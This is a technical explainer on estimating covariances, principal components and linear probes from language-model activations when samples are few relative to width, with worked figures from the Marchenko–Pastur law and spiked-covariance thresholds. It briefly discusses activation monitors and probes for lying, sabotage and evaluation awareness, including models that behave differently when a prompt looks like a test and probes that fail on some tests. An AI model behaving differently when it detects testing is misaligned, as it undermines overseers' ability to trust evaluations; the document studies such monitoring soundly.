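# Estimating structure from neural network activations when samples are few relative to width

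## What is estimated from activations, and when are there too few samples?

Interpretability research studies how neural networks work internally, and most of its methods start from activations. When a language model processes a text, each layer produces a vector of d numbers, called an activation, for each token (a word or a piece of a word). The layer's width, d, is typically a few thousand. Researchers look for structure in these vectors, such as a direction that separates true statements from false ones, or a few directions that account for most of the variation. They use ordinary statistical methods that predate these networks.

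Those tools work best with few variables and many observations, but activation datasets often have many variables and few observations. In *High-Dimensional Statistics*, Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026) describe their field as the study of datasets whose number of features is proportional to the sample size or exceeds it. They note that many methods that invert a matrix become unstable or ill-posed on such data. Often the software still returns a direction or a matrix without any visible error, but part of the result, and sometimes all of it, depends on which samples the researcher happened to draw. A spurious direction is one that an estimator returns because of sampling noise, selection or preprocessing, and that has no counterpart in the population.

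Such errors now affect more than research, because companies use these estimates to monitor deployed models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) reports that the team's work at Google DeepMind informed the misuse detectors now running on user-facing versions of Gemini. Lindsey of Anthropic writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that newer models do more of their thinking without putting it into words, so deploying monitors that inspect activations directly is more urgent.

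### The basic objects

Let x₁, …, xₙ be n activations from one layer, each a column of d numbers. Many studies take them from the residual stream, the running sum to which each layer of the network adds its output. The simplest estimate is the mean, the average activation:

x̄ = (1/n) ∑ᵢ xᵢ

The sample covariance records how the coordinates vary around that mean, alone and together:

S = (1/(n − 1)) ∑ᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)(xᵢ − x̄)ᵀ

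The sample covariance, S, is a d-by-d matrix with variances on its diagonal and covariances elsewhere. The population covariance, C, is the matrix S would approach with unlimited independent samples.

A principal component is an eigenvector of S, a direction vₖ that satisfies S vₖ = λₖ vₖ. The eigenvalue λₖ is the observed variance along that direction, and the first principal component is the direction with the greatest observed variance. Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps only the first few components.

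Whitening is a linear map that gives the data unit variance in every direction and removes all correlation between coordinates:

z = S^(−1/2) (x − x̄)

The map stretches directions with little variance and shrinks directions with a lot. It uses the inverse of S, so it exists only if every eigenvalue of S is positive.

The difference of means between two classes of activations, A and B, is w = x̄_A − x̄_B. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) uses this estimator to look for a model's recognition that it is being tested. It subtracts the average activation in deployment contexts from the average in testing contexts for each combination of 80 layers and six datasets, which yields 480 directions.

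A linear probe reads a property from an activation through a weighted sum, s(x) = wᵀx + b. In *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of probes for sabotage and deception, the weights w and the offset b minimise the logistic loss

(1/n) ∑ᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ s(xᵢ)))

where yᵢ is +1 for a falsehood and −1 otherwise. The loss is small when the score has the right sign and is far from zero. Training changes only w and b, and the language model itself stays frozen. Kramár and colleagues average wᵀx over all tokens of a prompt, so that each prompt gets one score.

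The choice of estimator is partly a matter of taste, since several of them produce a single direction in d-dimensional space. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) compares eight earlier linear probes for truth, lies and deception. Their developers obtained them by logistic regression, by PCA on the differences between paired activations, or by subtraction.

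### Why the sample count matters

A covariance matrix is symmetric, so at width d = 4,096 it has d(d + 1)/2 = 8,390,656 free entries. A set of 500 activation vectors contains 500 × 4,096 = 2,048,000 numbers, about a quarter as many. At least 2,049 samples are needed for the data to contain at least as many numbers as the matrix has free entries.

Each sample adds at most one direction to the sample covariance S, and subtracting the mean removes one, so S has rank at most n − 1. With 500 samples, it has at most 499 nonzero eigenvalues. In at least 3,597 other directions the observed variance is exactly zero, although the network's activations do vary there, and S has no inverse to use for whitening. Collecting more than 4,096 samples normally makes S invertible, but that alone doesn't make it accurate, because sampling noise still spreads its eigenvalues much more widely than the true ones.

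The mean of d-dimensional activations has only d entries, but its estimate can still have a large total error. Suppose every coordinate has variance 1 and the samples are independent. The average of n samples then has an error of variance 1/n in each coordinate. Across d coordinates the squared errors add up to about d/n, so the error vector has a typical length of √(d/n). For d = 4,096 and n = 64, each coordinate is typically off by about 0.125, while the whole vector is off by about 8. A real shift of 3 units along one direction would be easy to see in a plot of the activations along that direction, yet it is much shorter than the error vector.

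Intuition from two or three dimensions is unreliable here. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, give the example of a high-dimensional Gaussian, which has almost all of its mass in a thin shell at a constant distance from its centre. Sampling error in an average behaves the same way. Its direction is random but its length is nearly fixed, so the average almost never lands close to the true mean by luck.

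The ratio in that formula, γ = d/n, is called the aspect ratio. It is a better guide than n alone to whether there are too few samples, because a thousand samples are plenty for ten variables but few for 4,096. A linear probe has d + 1 free parameters, and with no more samples than that it can usually separate the training data perfectly under any labels, including random ones. Design choices can raise γ even when n stays the same. For example, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a study of defences for Anthropic's models, trains a linear probe on the concatenated activations of all layers of Claude Sonnet 4. In a model with 32 layers of width 4,096, concatenating them would raise d from 4,096 to 131,072.

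### Tokens are cheap, but labels are not

Samples are usually plentiful for estimating the covariance of a layer over general text. A model produces one activation per token, and researchers can run it over as much text as they like, so n can reach millions and γ can fall below 0.01. Many questions in interpretability, however, concern something narrower than general text.

The samples are often contrast pairs, two prompts that differ only in the property of interest, and someone has to write them. One of the eight lie detectors comes from a single pair, the question "Are you a helpful AI?" answered once with yes and once with no. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind describes research on models that behave differently when a prompt looks like a test. He says the method that worked was taking the difference in activations between one pair of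 prompts.

Labelled examples of a concept can run out because only so many exist. Von Klinski and colleagues train a probe partly on statements about the symbols of chemical elements, and there are only 118 known elements. Rephrasing the same facts adds rows to the dataset without adding elements.

Collecting examples of rare behaviour takes a lot of work. For their main test, the same researchers wanted false answers that models gave spontaneously while playing a character, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They set up 15 characters with about 100 questions each. An automated pipeline wrote and revised the questions, and a language model judged the answers. The researchers kept only questions that worked on all three models, and the first author checked these by hand. This left 1,486 questions, each with one true and one false answer from each model, for a total of 8,916 responses.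 One of the models, Llama 3.3 70B, has a width of 8,192, which is about 5.5 dimensions for every false answer it gave. A covariance estimated within one character would use about 100 answers and have a rank of about 99.

In other studies, n is small because each prompt, or each group of prompts, yields one vector. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) maps the characters that a chat model can adopt by running PCA on one vector per role, with 377 to 463 roles depending on the model. Between 4 and 19 components account for 70% of the variance among these vectors. More responses per role would make each vector more precise but would not increase n, which is the number of roles.

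Unlabelled text can also provide too few samples. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (Cagnetta and Acevedo, 2026) used 500 texts to measure how similar activations are at two positions in the same text. That is a reasonable number for this measure, which sums over all coordinates to give one value for each distance between positions. Cagnetta and Acevedo mention extending the work to the full matrix of covariances between two positions. For Gemma 2 9B, which has a width of 3,584, that matrix would have 12,845,056 entries, and an estimate from the centred activations of 500 texts would have a rank of at most 499.

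| Study and model | Estimate | Samples (n) | Width (d) | γ = d/n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| von Klinski and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B | Probe from one contrast pair | 1 pair | 8,192 | 8,192 |
| *The Assistant Axis*, Gemma 2 27B | Principal components of role vectors | 377–463 roles | 4,608 | 10–12 |
| Cagnetta and Acevedo, Gemma 2 9B | Similarity between positions | 500 texts | 3,584 | 7.2 |
| *The Assistant Axis*, Gemma 2 27B | Variance in ordinary chats that the role components explain | 18,777 responses | 4,608 | 0.25 |
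| von Klinski and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B | Logistic probe on the largest training set | 129,776 responses | 8,192 | 0.06 |

A high γ does not by itself invalidate a result. A single pair can be enough if the contrast is strong and a separate experiment confirms the direction by adding it to the activations and checking that the model's behaviour changes. Without such a check, relying on a single pair is risky. Von Klinski and colleagues tested probes on answers that Llama 3.3 70B gave in character. They scored each probe by the probability that it ranks a true answer above a false one, so 0.5 is chance. The two probes trained on a single pair scored 0.549 and 0.196, while most of the others scored between 0.86 and 0.94. The training sets also differ in content, so sample size may not be the only reason for the gap.

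A probe can also be unreliable when γ is low. The probe with 129,776 training responses scored 0.906 on the same answers, but only 0.032 on a test where the correct answers broke a formatting instruction and the wrong ones obeyed it. This suggests that it had learned compliance along with truth. Training on more samples of the same kind would have given a more precise estimate of the same mixture.

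### Dependent samples

So far, n has meant the number of independent samples, but tokens are not independent. Neighbouring tokens share a sentence, and all the tokens in a document share its subject, language and style. Survey statisticians had the same problem when they interviewed whole households or villages, and their correction also applies to tokens.

Take groups of m samples in which any two members of a group have correlation ρ. The sum of one group then has variance mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ², where independent samples would give mσ². The ratio of the two is the design effect:

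design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

The effective sample size is the raw count divided by the design effect. Suppose a researcher collects a million tokens, 1,000 from each of 1,000 documents, and ρ is 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 999 × 0.1 = 100.9, so for estimating a mean, the million tokens are equivalent to about 9,900 independent ones. At a width of 4,096, γ rises from 0.004 to 0.41. Adding more documents would increase the effective sample size, but using longer ones would barely help, because that size cannot exceed the number of documents divided by ρ, which is 10,000 here.

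Prompts from one template are correlated, like tokens from one document. A thousand prompts from ten templates, with ρ = 0.3 within each template, give about as much information as 33 independent ones. A language model that reads from left to right also computes identical activations for two prompts until the first token where they differ, so the shared opening tokens add no new samples. In Cagnetta and Acevedo's artificial language of 32 symbols, the activation at the first position depends only on the first symbol, so their 262,144 sentences supply only 32 distinct vectors there.

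The formula assumes that any two tokens in a document are equally correlated, regardless of the distance between them. This assumption is fairly reasonable for deep layers. In the five open models that Cagnetta and Acevedo examined, the similarity between positions falls with distance, but in the deepest layers it levels off to a plateau that extends across the whole context. The plateau comes from an offset that all tokens in a text share, and it grows with depth. The offset remained when they shuffled the tokens within each text in one of the models, so drawing tokens from a text in random order does not make them independent. Some dependence is present even before training. In a small transformer with random weights, the correlation between positions was already 0.066 in the fourth layer, because each position averages over much the same preceding text. With 31 tokens per sentence, this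 correlation gives a design effect of about 3.

The formula above holds for a mean. For a variance, the design effect depends on the correlation between squared deviations, which is ρ² for Gaussian data. In the million-token example, the design effect for variances is then only about 11, which leaves about 91,000 effective samples. But ρ also differs between directions. The similarity that Cagnetta and Acevedo measure is a variance-weighted average over directions, and individual directions can be far from it. Along a direction that tracks the subject of a document, ρ might be 0.9, which would make the million tokens equivalent to about 1,200 independent samples even for a variance. Interpretability researchers look for features like topic, register and language, so the directions that interest them most may well have the fewest independent samples.

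Training sets for probes have the same structure. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), each example is a factual statement that the model appears to make under an instruction to be honest or dishonest. Every token of the statement except the last five becomes a separate row for the logistic regression, so a 20-token statement gives 15 rows. If ρ were 0.5, those 15 rows would carry less information than two independent rows. Pairing the honest and dishonest versions helps because subtracting one from the other cancels whatever they share, but this leaves at most one independent difference per statement.

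It is safest to count documents, templates or statements as n, and to take one activation from each or average within each. If that wastes too much data, an estimate can be checked directly by repeating it with more samples, even if ρ is unknown. Cagnetta and Acevedo did this for their artificial language, where they estimated how much of each activation's variance each hidden variable explains. Pure noise also explains a little, but its share shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of sentences, while a real share does not. They ran the estimate on 65,536 and on 262,144 sentences, which should shrink the noise by a factor of four, and reported only the values that changed by less than a factor of two.

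## How far does a sample covariance stray from the true one?

Even when samples are independent, their covariance can differ greatly from the population covariance, by an amount mathematicians can predict. In the simplest case, the population has no structure. Its activations vary equally in every direction, so the population covariance C is the identity matrix and all d of its eigenvalues equal 1. The eigenvalues of the sample covariance S also average about 1, but they can spread so widely that the activations seem to vary far more in some directions than in others.

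### The Marchenko–Pastur law

Marchenko and Pastur described this spread in 1967. If the width d and the sample count n both grow while γ = d/n stays fixed, the nonzero eigenvalues of S fill the interval between two edges:

λ₋ = (1 − √γ)² and λ₊ = (1 + √γ)²

Their density at a point λ inside the interval is

ρ(λ) = √((λ₊ − λ)(λ − λ₋)) / (2πγλ)

If each coordinate has variance σ² instead of 1, both edges are multiplied by σ². When d exceeds n, a fraction 1 − 1/γ of the eigenvalues is exactly zero (*Quantifying the failure of symmetry learning in linear diffusion models*, 2026).

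The Marchenko–Pastur law does not require Gaussian data. *Pruning Deep Neural Networks via the Marchenko–Pastur Distribution* (2026) states it for data whose entries are independent draws from one distribution with mean zero and a finite fourth moment (the average of the fourth power). Subtracting the sample mean first makes no difference in the limit, as Bun, Bouchaud and Potters (2016) explain in *Cleaning large Correlation Matrices*.

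For a width of 4,096 and a population in which every eigenvalue is 1, the law gives these ranges:

| Independent samples (n) | γ | Range of the nonzero eigenvalues of S | Typical error along one direction fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,720,000 | 0.0024 | 0.90 to 1.10 | 0.001 |
| 40,960 | 0.1 | 0.47 to 1.73 | 0.007 |
| 8,192 | 0.5 | 0.086 to 2.91 | 0.016 |
| 4,096 | 1 | 0 to 4 | 0.022 |
| 500 | 8.2 | 3.5 to 14.9 | 0.063 |

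With ten samples per dimension, the largest eigenvalue of the sample covariance is still 3.7 times the smallest, and with two samples per dimension it is 34 times as large. With 500 samples in total, every nonzero eigenvalue is at least 3.5 times too large.

The variance along a direction chosen before seeing the data is easy to estimate. For Gaussian data, the typical relative error is √(2/n), or about 2% when n is 4,096. But PCA finds the direction in which this particular sample varies most. With 4,096 samples in 4,096 dimensions, there are so many directions that one of them will have an observed variance of almost 4, even when the true variance is 1 in every direction.

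In the population, any half of the dimensions holds exactly 50% of the variance. At n = 4,096, however, the top tenth of the components account for 31% of the observed variance and the top half for 89%. A researcher who plotted these eigenvalues in descending order could easily conclude, wrongly, that the layer makes little use of half its dimensions.

Repeating the experiment with a new sample of the same size would not expose the mistake, because the curve would be almost the same, though the eigenvectors would be unrelated. The spectrum of a large random matrix hardly varies from one draw to the next, a property that Burda and Jarosz (2021) rely on in *Cleaning large-dimensional covariance matrices for correlated samples*. Changing the sample size would expose the mistake, because the spread depends on γ.

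The smallest eigenvalues cause the most trouble for methods that invert S. For any population covariance, Bun and colleagues show that the average eigenvalue of S⁻¹ is 1/(1 − γ) times that of C⁻¹ when γ is below 1. This factor is 2 at n = 8,192 and grows without limit as n falls towards d.

### Steep spectra

Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. In *Spectral Lens*, Liu, Paquette and Sous (2026) trained language models with 12, 36 and 48 layers and fitted a power law to the eigenvalues of their activation covariances, with the j-th largest eigenvalue proportional to j^(−α). The exponents they plot lie roughly between 0.6 and 1.

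Power-law decay in the spectrum need not reflect anything a network has learned. Paquette, Xiao and Zhu (2026) prove in *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* that when data with a power-law spectrum pass through random weights and a polynomial nonlinearity, the spectrum keeps the same exponent, apart from a logarithmic correction.

Marchenko and Pastur's result also covers populations like these. For any C, the sample covariance behaves like C^(1/2) W C^(1/2), where W is the sample covariance of data with an identity population. Sampling noise is therefore larger in directions where the true variance is larger. The eigenvalues μ₁, …, μ_d of C determine those of S through the equation

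g(z) = (1/d) ∑ⱼ 1 / (z − μⱼ(1 − γ + γ z g(z)))

where g(z) is the average of 1/(z − λᵢ) over the eigenvalues λᵢ of S. Since g is on both sides, the equation usually needs a numerical solution. Just below the real axis, the imaginary part of g divided by π is the density of the sample eigenvalues. Going from C to S in this way is routine. A researcher with data needs the reverse, which Bun and colleagues describe as numerically unstable.

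The equation also implies that, if the activations are scaled so that the average eigenvalue is 1, the average squared eigenvalue of S exceeds that of C by γ. With n = d, it doubles from 1 to 2 for an identity population covariance, but rises only from 85.1 to 86.1 for a population of width 4,096 with eigenvalues proportional to 1/j. The relative increase is small for this steep spectrum, but squaring gives almost all the weight to the largest eigenvalues, so the average barely reflects errors in the smaller ones.

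Koltchinskii and Lounici (2014) explain why the top of a steep spectrum is fairly safe in *Concentration Inequalities and Moment Bounds for Sample Covariance Operators*. Their result depends on the effective rank, which is the total variance divided by the largest eigenvalue:

r = tr(C) / ‖C‖

The effective rank is d for an identity covariance and 1 if all the variance lies in one direction. For independent Gaussian samples with mean zero, the expected error is of the order

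‖C‖ × max(√(r/n), r/n)

The error is ‖S − C‖, the largest difference between the variances that the sample covariance S and the true covariance C give along any direction. No eigenvalue of S can be off by more than this. The formula leaves out a constant factor. When the true covariance is the identity and n = d, the formula gives 1, but the actual error is 3 because the largest eigenvalue of S is 4 instead of 1.

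In the 1/j example, r is only 8.9. With 4,096 samples, the formula gives an error of about 5% of the largest eigenvalue, or perhaps two or three times that with the constant. The sample's largest eigenvalue is therefore a reasonable estimate of the true one. But the eigenvalue at rank 1,000 is 0.1% of the largest, so the bound allows an error fifty times its size. Only the first 19 eigenvalues are larger than the 5% error.

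*Financial Applications of Random Matrix Theory* makes a similar comparison for correlations between stock returns. A large eigenvalue that stands apart from the rest has an uncertainty of order 1/√n, while the uncertainty in the bulk is of order √γ, where n is the number of samples and γ is the width divided by n. For 500 samples at width 4,096, these are about 0.04 and 2.9.

When n is smaller than d, S has too few directions to represent the tail correctly. Its total variance is correct on average, but 500 samples can spread that variance over only 499 directions. In the 1/j example, 24% of the true variance lies outside the 499 strongest directions. S includes all of that variance in its 499 nonzero eigenvalues, which barely changes the largest but considerably inflates the smaller ones as a group.

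Sampling error affects fitted exponents. Liu and colleagues fitted theirs at ranks 100 to 200 in the smallest models and 400 to 800 in the largest, well below the top of the spectrum. They found that models trained to the same loss with different batch sizes had different exponents, and that the exponent early in training predicted how many tokens a model would need to reach a target loss. They measured all the models on the same held-out text, so sampling error probably affects the exponents in similar ways, and the ranking of the models is more trustworthy than the exponents' values.

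### How networks break the assumptions

The claim that the largest eigenvalues are easy to estimate assumes that no rare observations dominate them, but in many language models some do. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that a few activations can be 100,000 times larger than others. In LLaMA2-7B these occur in two coordinates, and only at the first token and at the first full stop or newline. Their values stay largely the same whatever the input.

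*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) shows how a large first-token activation affects the spectrum. Let M be the squared length of the first token's activation and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. Before the mean is subtracted, the strongest direction holds at least M/(M + R) of the total squared length. If the first activation in a 1,000-token text is 1,000 times as long as each of the others, this lower bound is 99.9%.

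In the six models the researchers examined, the length of the first token's activation vector rose by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. They then deleted the output of one component of Llama 3 8B at the first token, which prevented both the massive activation and the collapse into one direction. The entropy of the spectrum, which is near zero when a single direction dominates, stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02.

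Massive activations give a coordinate very heavy tails. Suppose texts are 1,000 tokens long, and a coordinate equals 1,000 at the first token of each text and has mean 0 and variance 1 elsewhere. Its overall variance is about 1,000, nearly all of it from the first tokens. A random sample of 4,096 tokens contains about four first tokens, give or take two, so the estimated variance can easily be off by half. For a Gaussian coordinate, the error would be about 2%. The fourth moment is finite, as the law requires, but it is so large that the law is a poor approximation at this sample size.

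In such a layer, a low effective rank does not ensure that the error is small compared with the variance in every direction. If the other 4,095 coordinates each have variance 1, the effective rank is about 5. Even if the large coordinate were Gaussian, Koltchinskii and Lounici's formula would give an error of 3.5% of the largest eigenvalue at n = 4,096. Since that eigenvalue is 1,000, the error would be 35 times the true variance in any other direction. Removing the large coordinate raises the effective rank to 4,095, which is the worst case again.

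The choice of model matters, and the choice of tokens may too. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports activations of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but a maximum of 30 to 40 in Llama 3 8B. In models with massive activations, one or two components account for 50% to 90% of the variance in the middle layers, while in the other models it takes hundreds of components to account for that much. Yet Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found very large first-token activations in almost every layer of Llama 3 8B. The two studies may have differed in whether they included the first token.

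Robust estimators handle heavy tails by giving less weight to vectors that lie unusually far out. Bun and colleagues cite a result that one such estimator restores the ordinary Marchenko–Pastur law for the multivariate Student distribution, a standard heavy-tailed model. However, this distribution has equally heavy tails in every direction, unlike a network whose extreme values are confined to two coordinates. The estimator also uses an inverse covariance, so it is of little help when n is smaller than d.

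Dependence between tokens spreads the sample eigenvalues further. Burda and Jarosz extend the general equation to correlated samples, including the case in which the correlation between tokens t and s is e^(−|t−s|/τ). For an identity population, the variance of the sample eigenvalues is γ when tokens are independent and γ × coth(1/τ) when their correlation decays this way. If τ is 10 tokens, coth(1/τ) is about 10, so 40,960 consecutive tokens give about the same eigenvalue variance as 4,096 independent ones.

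Their model assumes that correlations fade at the same rate in every coordinate, but language models don't meet this condition. Cagnetta and Acevedo tested five models with sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features, few of them active at once. Removing one feature that had stayed active over a long run of tokens reduced the similarity between positions by 3% to 13%, while removing a short-lived one reduced it by at most 0.7%.

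### Is the noise in language-model activations isotropic?

Several researchers have nevertheless compared language-model activations with the basic law. They usually treat eigenvalues inside the predicted interval as noise and those above it as signal. However, a real direction can also produce an eigenvalue inside the interval if its variance is below a certain threshold. Researchers in finance have long used the same approach. Bun and colleagues report that most eigenvalues of stock-return correlations roughly match the law, while a few lie far above the interval. Even there, *Financial Applications of Random Matrix Theory* reports systematic deviations from the fit.

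Ettori, Darabi and colleagues (2025) argue in *EigenTrack* that the law describes language-model activations well because layer normalisation centres and rescales the activations and training leaves the coordinates only weakly correlated. But layer normalisation rescales each vector across its own coordinates, which does not give the coordinates equal variance across tokens or remove the correlations between them. The steep spectra that Liu and colleagues measured are also far from isotropic.

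Their data also fit the law's assumptions poorly. Each matrix covers a short run of consecutive tokens, 30 in the tests that *Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models* (Ettori, 2026) summarises, and each token's vector joins the activations of several layers. With eight layers of width 4,096, γ would be about 1,092, and under the law all 30 nonzero eigenvalues would lie within about 6% of their average. This could happen only if neighbouring tokens were almost uncorrelated, so distance from the law largely measures how similar the tokens are.

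Ettori and colleagues use this distance, along with other features of the spectrum, to detect hallucinations. Their detector ranks a hallucinated passage above a factual one 82% to 94% of the time. This does not show that the law fits, because the detector is a classifier trained on labelled examples and can use any difference between the spectra of the two kinds of text. They also report that hallucinated passages have larger leading eigenvalues, which is hard to reconcile with their hypothesis that hallucination moves activations towards isotropic noise.

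Ettori's summary also describes compressing networks by keeping only directions whose eigenvalues exceed λ₊ = σ²(1 + √γ)². This removed 81% of the parameters of BERT-base, an older language model, and accuracy rose by an average of 1.8% across three tasks. Because the model was retrained after each compression step, the result shows that it could perform those tasks without the discarded directions, but not that those directions contained only noise.

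The method needs a single noise variance, σ², which Ettori sets to a quantile of the observed eigenvalues. Quantiles around the median worked best, and higher ones removed too much. In a steep spectrum, this choice largely determines how many directions count as signal. For the 1/j population with γ = 0.1, if we assume for simplicity that the sample eigenvalues are accurate, 1,182 directions count as signal when σ² is the median eigenvalue and only 265 when it is the mean, although the population has no boundary at either point.

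Kim, Shin and Park (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, use the law more cautiously. They study a gate that multiplies the output of attention by learned values between 0 and 1. For 16 texts of 512 tokens, they computed the covariance between tokens, rather than between coordinates, before and after the gate. The share of variance above λ₊ was lower after the gate. Before the gate, the leading direction often matched the pattern of attention to the few tokens that attract most of it. They call the isotropic model an idealised reference and note that the gated covariance is generally not isotropic. Their comparison does not depend on the model being true, because they use the same threshold before and after the gate.

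A more basic reason to doubt that the bulk of an activation spectrum is noise is the lack of measurement error. In normal use, a network computes the same activations every time it processes the same text. The noise in S comes from the choice of texts and would disappear with enough independent texts. The smaller eigenvalues would remain, and they would reflect real variation between activations.

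Isotropic noise is easier to defend as an approximation for the tail alone. *On the Spectral Flattening of Quantized Embeddings* (2026) derives a power law for the eigenvalues of embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at a model's input, from token frequencies and treats only the tail as white noise. But a power-law tail is not flat either. With α = 1, the eigenvalue at rank 1,000 is four times the one at rank 4,000.

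A researcher can check how much of the spread in the bulk of the eigenvalues is sampling noise by adding independent texts. With a true covariance equal to the identity and a width of 4,096, going from 4,096 to 16,384 samples would narrow the range of eigenvalues from 0–4 to 0.25–2.25. If the bulk of a real spectrum hardly changes after a similar increase, most of its spread comes from the true covariance.

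## When is a principal component a real direction?

PCA returns a first component for any sample, even one of pure noise, because some direction always has the greatest observed variance. Whether that direction also stands out in the population depends on its true variance and on the aspect ratio, γ = d/n.

### One direction in noise

Statisticians study this question with the spiked covariance model, in which the population has variance ℓ along one direction, v, and variance 1 along every other. *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026) gives the behaviour of PCA on Gaussian samples from this model when d and n grow and γ stays fixed. The first component carries information about v only if

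ℓ > 1 + √γ

This is the Baik–Ben Arous–Péché threshold. Above it, the largest sample eigenvalue separates from the noise bulk and approaches

λ₁ = ℓ(1 + γ/(ℓ − 1))

and the squared cosine between the first component and v approaches

cos² = (1 − γ/(ℓ − 1)²) / (1 + γ/(ℓ − 1))

Below the threshold, the largest eigenvalue converges to the upper edge of the bulk and the first component becomes orthogonal to v (*Sparse PCA*, 2024), even though v is still the direction of greatest variance in the population. Some papers, including Kim et al., state the threshold for the extra variance alone, ℓ − 1, which must exceed √γ.

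Take 256 activations of width 4,096, so that γ is 16. The threshold is then 5, and the noise bulk ends at 25.

| True variance along v (ℓ) | Largest sample eigenvalue | Cosine between first component and v | True variance along first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 25.2 | 0.29 | 1.4 |
| 9 | 27 | 0.50 | 3 |
| 17 | 34 | 0.68 | 8.5 |
| 50 | 66 | 0.87 | 38 |
| 100 | 116 | 0.93 | 86 |

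A direction with nine times the noise variance gives an eigenvalue of 27, just above the noise edge, and a first component 60 degrees from the true direction. The eigenvalue also overstates the variance along that component, which would be only 3 in new activations. For the same direction, the estimate needs about 2,500 samples to reach a cosine of 0.9 with the true direction and about 28,000 to reach 0.99.

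The threshold is less sharp with real sample sizes. *Finite sample approximation results for principal component analysis* (2009) points out that for fixed d and n, the probability that the first component loses its relation to v grows gradually.

Johnstone and Lu (2009), in *Sparse Principal Components Analysis*, prove that in their model the first component converges to the true direction only if d/n goes to zero. They propose keeping only the coordinates with the largest sample variance before running PCA, which works if the signal is confined to a few coordinates. In a language model, however, this would select the coordinates with massive activations and could miss a concept, which may be spread thinly over thousands of coordinates.

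A very strong direction can be estimated from far fewer samples. *A General Framework For Consistency of Principal Component Analysis* (2012) covers signals that grow with the width, for which the accuracy of the first component depends on d/(nℓ). If a massive activation gives one direction a variance of 1,000, this ratio is 0.016 in the example and the cosine is 0.99. The accuracy of the later components still depends on d/n, so the first component can be almost exact while the second, from the same data, is mostly noise.

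Repeating the analysis on new data shows how accurate a component is. *Surprising Asymptotic Conical Structure in Critical Sample Eigen-Directions* (Marron, 2013) studies a setting in which n stays fixed as d grows and the estimates lie at random positions on a cone around the true direction. Something similar holds in the example with ℓ = 9. Components from two separate sets of 256 activations both have a cosine of 0.5 with v, and their errors are almost orthogonal, so their cosine with each other is about 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, ignoring the sign. The square root of the cosine between two replications therefore estimates each one's cosine with v. Random directions at this width typically have a cosine of 0.016, so a researcher who compared 0.25 only with chance would report a successful replication.

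### How many components to keep

A researcher with a list of eigenvalues has to decide how many of them are significant, which the review *High Dimensional Statistical Inference and Random Matrices* calls a key question in practice. Several common methods exist, and they can disagree about whether the eigenvalue of 27 is significant.

The Tracy–Widom distribution describes how the largest eigenvalue of pure noise varies from sample to sample. With 256 samples at width 4,096, this eigenvalue is about 24.8, give or take 0.2, and exceeds 25.1 in only 5% of samples. An eigenvalue of 27 would easily pass a test based on this distribution. Yet its component is 60 degrees from the true direction, so statistical significance is weak evidence that the direction is accurate.

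The test assumes independent samples and noise with the same known variance in every direction. Activations have steep spectra, so the test rejects a hypothesis that was already implausible. Isotropic noise can still serve as a minimum standard. With such noise, 19 components could explain at most about 8% of the variance among the role vectors in *The Assistant Axis*. They explained 70%, so sampling noise alone can't account for it.

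A direction that passes the test may still have little effect on the network's output. An eigenvalue measures variance, and only an intervention can show whether changing a direction changes the output, although Ettori (2026), in *Spectral Geometry for Deep Learning*, describes outlying eigenvalues as carriers of causal information. Strong structure can also have more to do with a token's position than with its meaning, as in the leading directions that Kim and colleagues traced to attention sinks.

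Parallel analysis makes fewer assumptions about the noise. It shuffles each coordinate's values across samples, independently of the other coordinates, which keeps each coordinate's variance but destroys the correlations between them. It then repeats PCA on many shuffled copies and keeps the components whose eigenvalues exceed those from the shuffled data. SOCR, a statistics teaching resource from the University of Michigan, lists it among the standard methods. In the example, it would keep the component with eigenvalue 27, much like the Tracy–Widom test.

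Strong components can cause parallel analysis to miss weaker ones. Suppose the noise variance is 1, and a strong direction spread evenly over all 4,096 coordinates adds another 1 to the variance of each. Shuffling turns the added variance into noise, which raises the noise edge from 25 to 50. A second direction with a true variance of 30 has a sample eigenvalue of about 47, so parallel analysis rejects it, even though the sample component has a cosine of 0.8 with the true direction. Removing each accepted component before shuffling again reduces this problem.

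Shuffling doesn't remove extreme values, so they can still produce large eigenvalues. In *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory*, Prakash and Martin (2026) shuffled the entries of trained weight matrices and still found eigenvalues far beyond the noise edge in some of them. Those outliers often involved the largest weights. Massive activations should have the same effect, because a coordinate with a variance of 1,000 still has that variance after its values are shuffled. If the rule compares every component with the largest eigenvalue of the shuffled data, it will reject almost all the other components.

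Dependence between tokens causes the opposite error. Shuffling single tokens removes the dependence between neighbours, so the shuffled data behave like a larger independent sample. Their noise edge is then too low, and the method keeps too many components. When documents have equal length, shuffling whole documents within each column preserves most of the dependence.

Gavish and Donoho derived a stricter cutoff in 2014. Their aim was to reconstruct a low-rank signal with the smallest total error, which means dropping a component if it would add more noise than signal. For noise of variance σ², it keeps eigenvalues above

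σ² [2(γ + 1) + 8γ / (γ + 1 + √(γ² + 14γ + 1))]

In the example this threshold is 37.3, so the component at 27 is discarded even though it reflects a real direction. A direction needs a true variance of about 20 to pass, and its estimate then has a cosine of about 0.73 with the true direction. The formula again assumes isotropic noise. If σ² is unknown, Gavish and Donoho infer it from the median singular value. For a steep spectrum, that choice is as arbitrary as Ettori's quantile. In the same 1/j example with γ = 0.1, Gavish and Donoho's rule would keep about 790 components.

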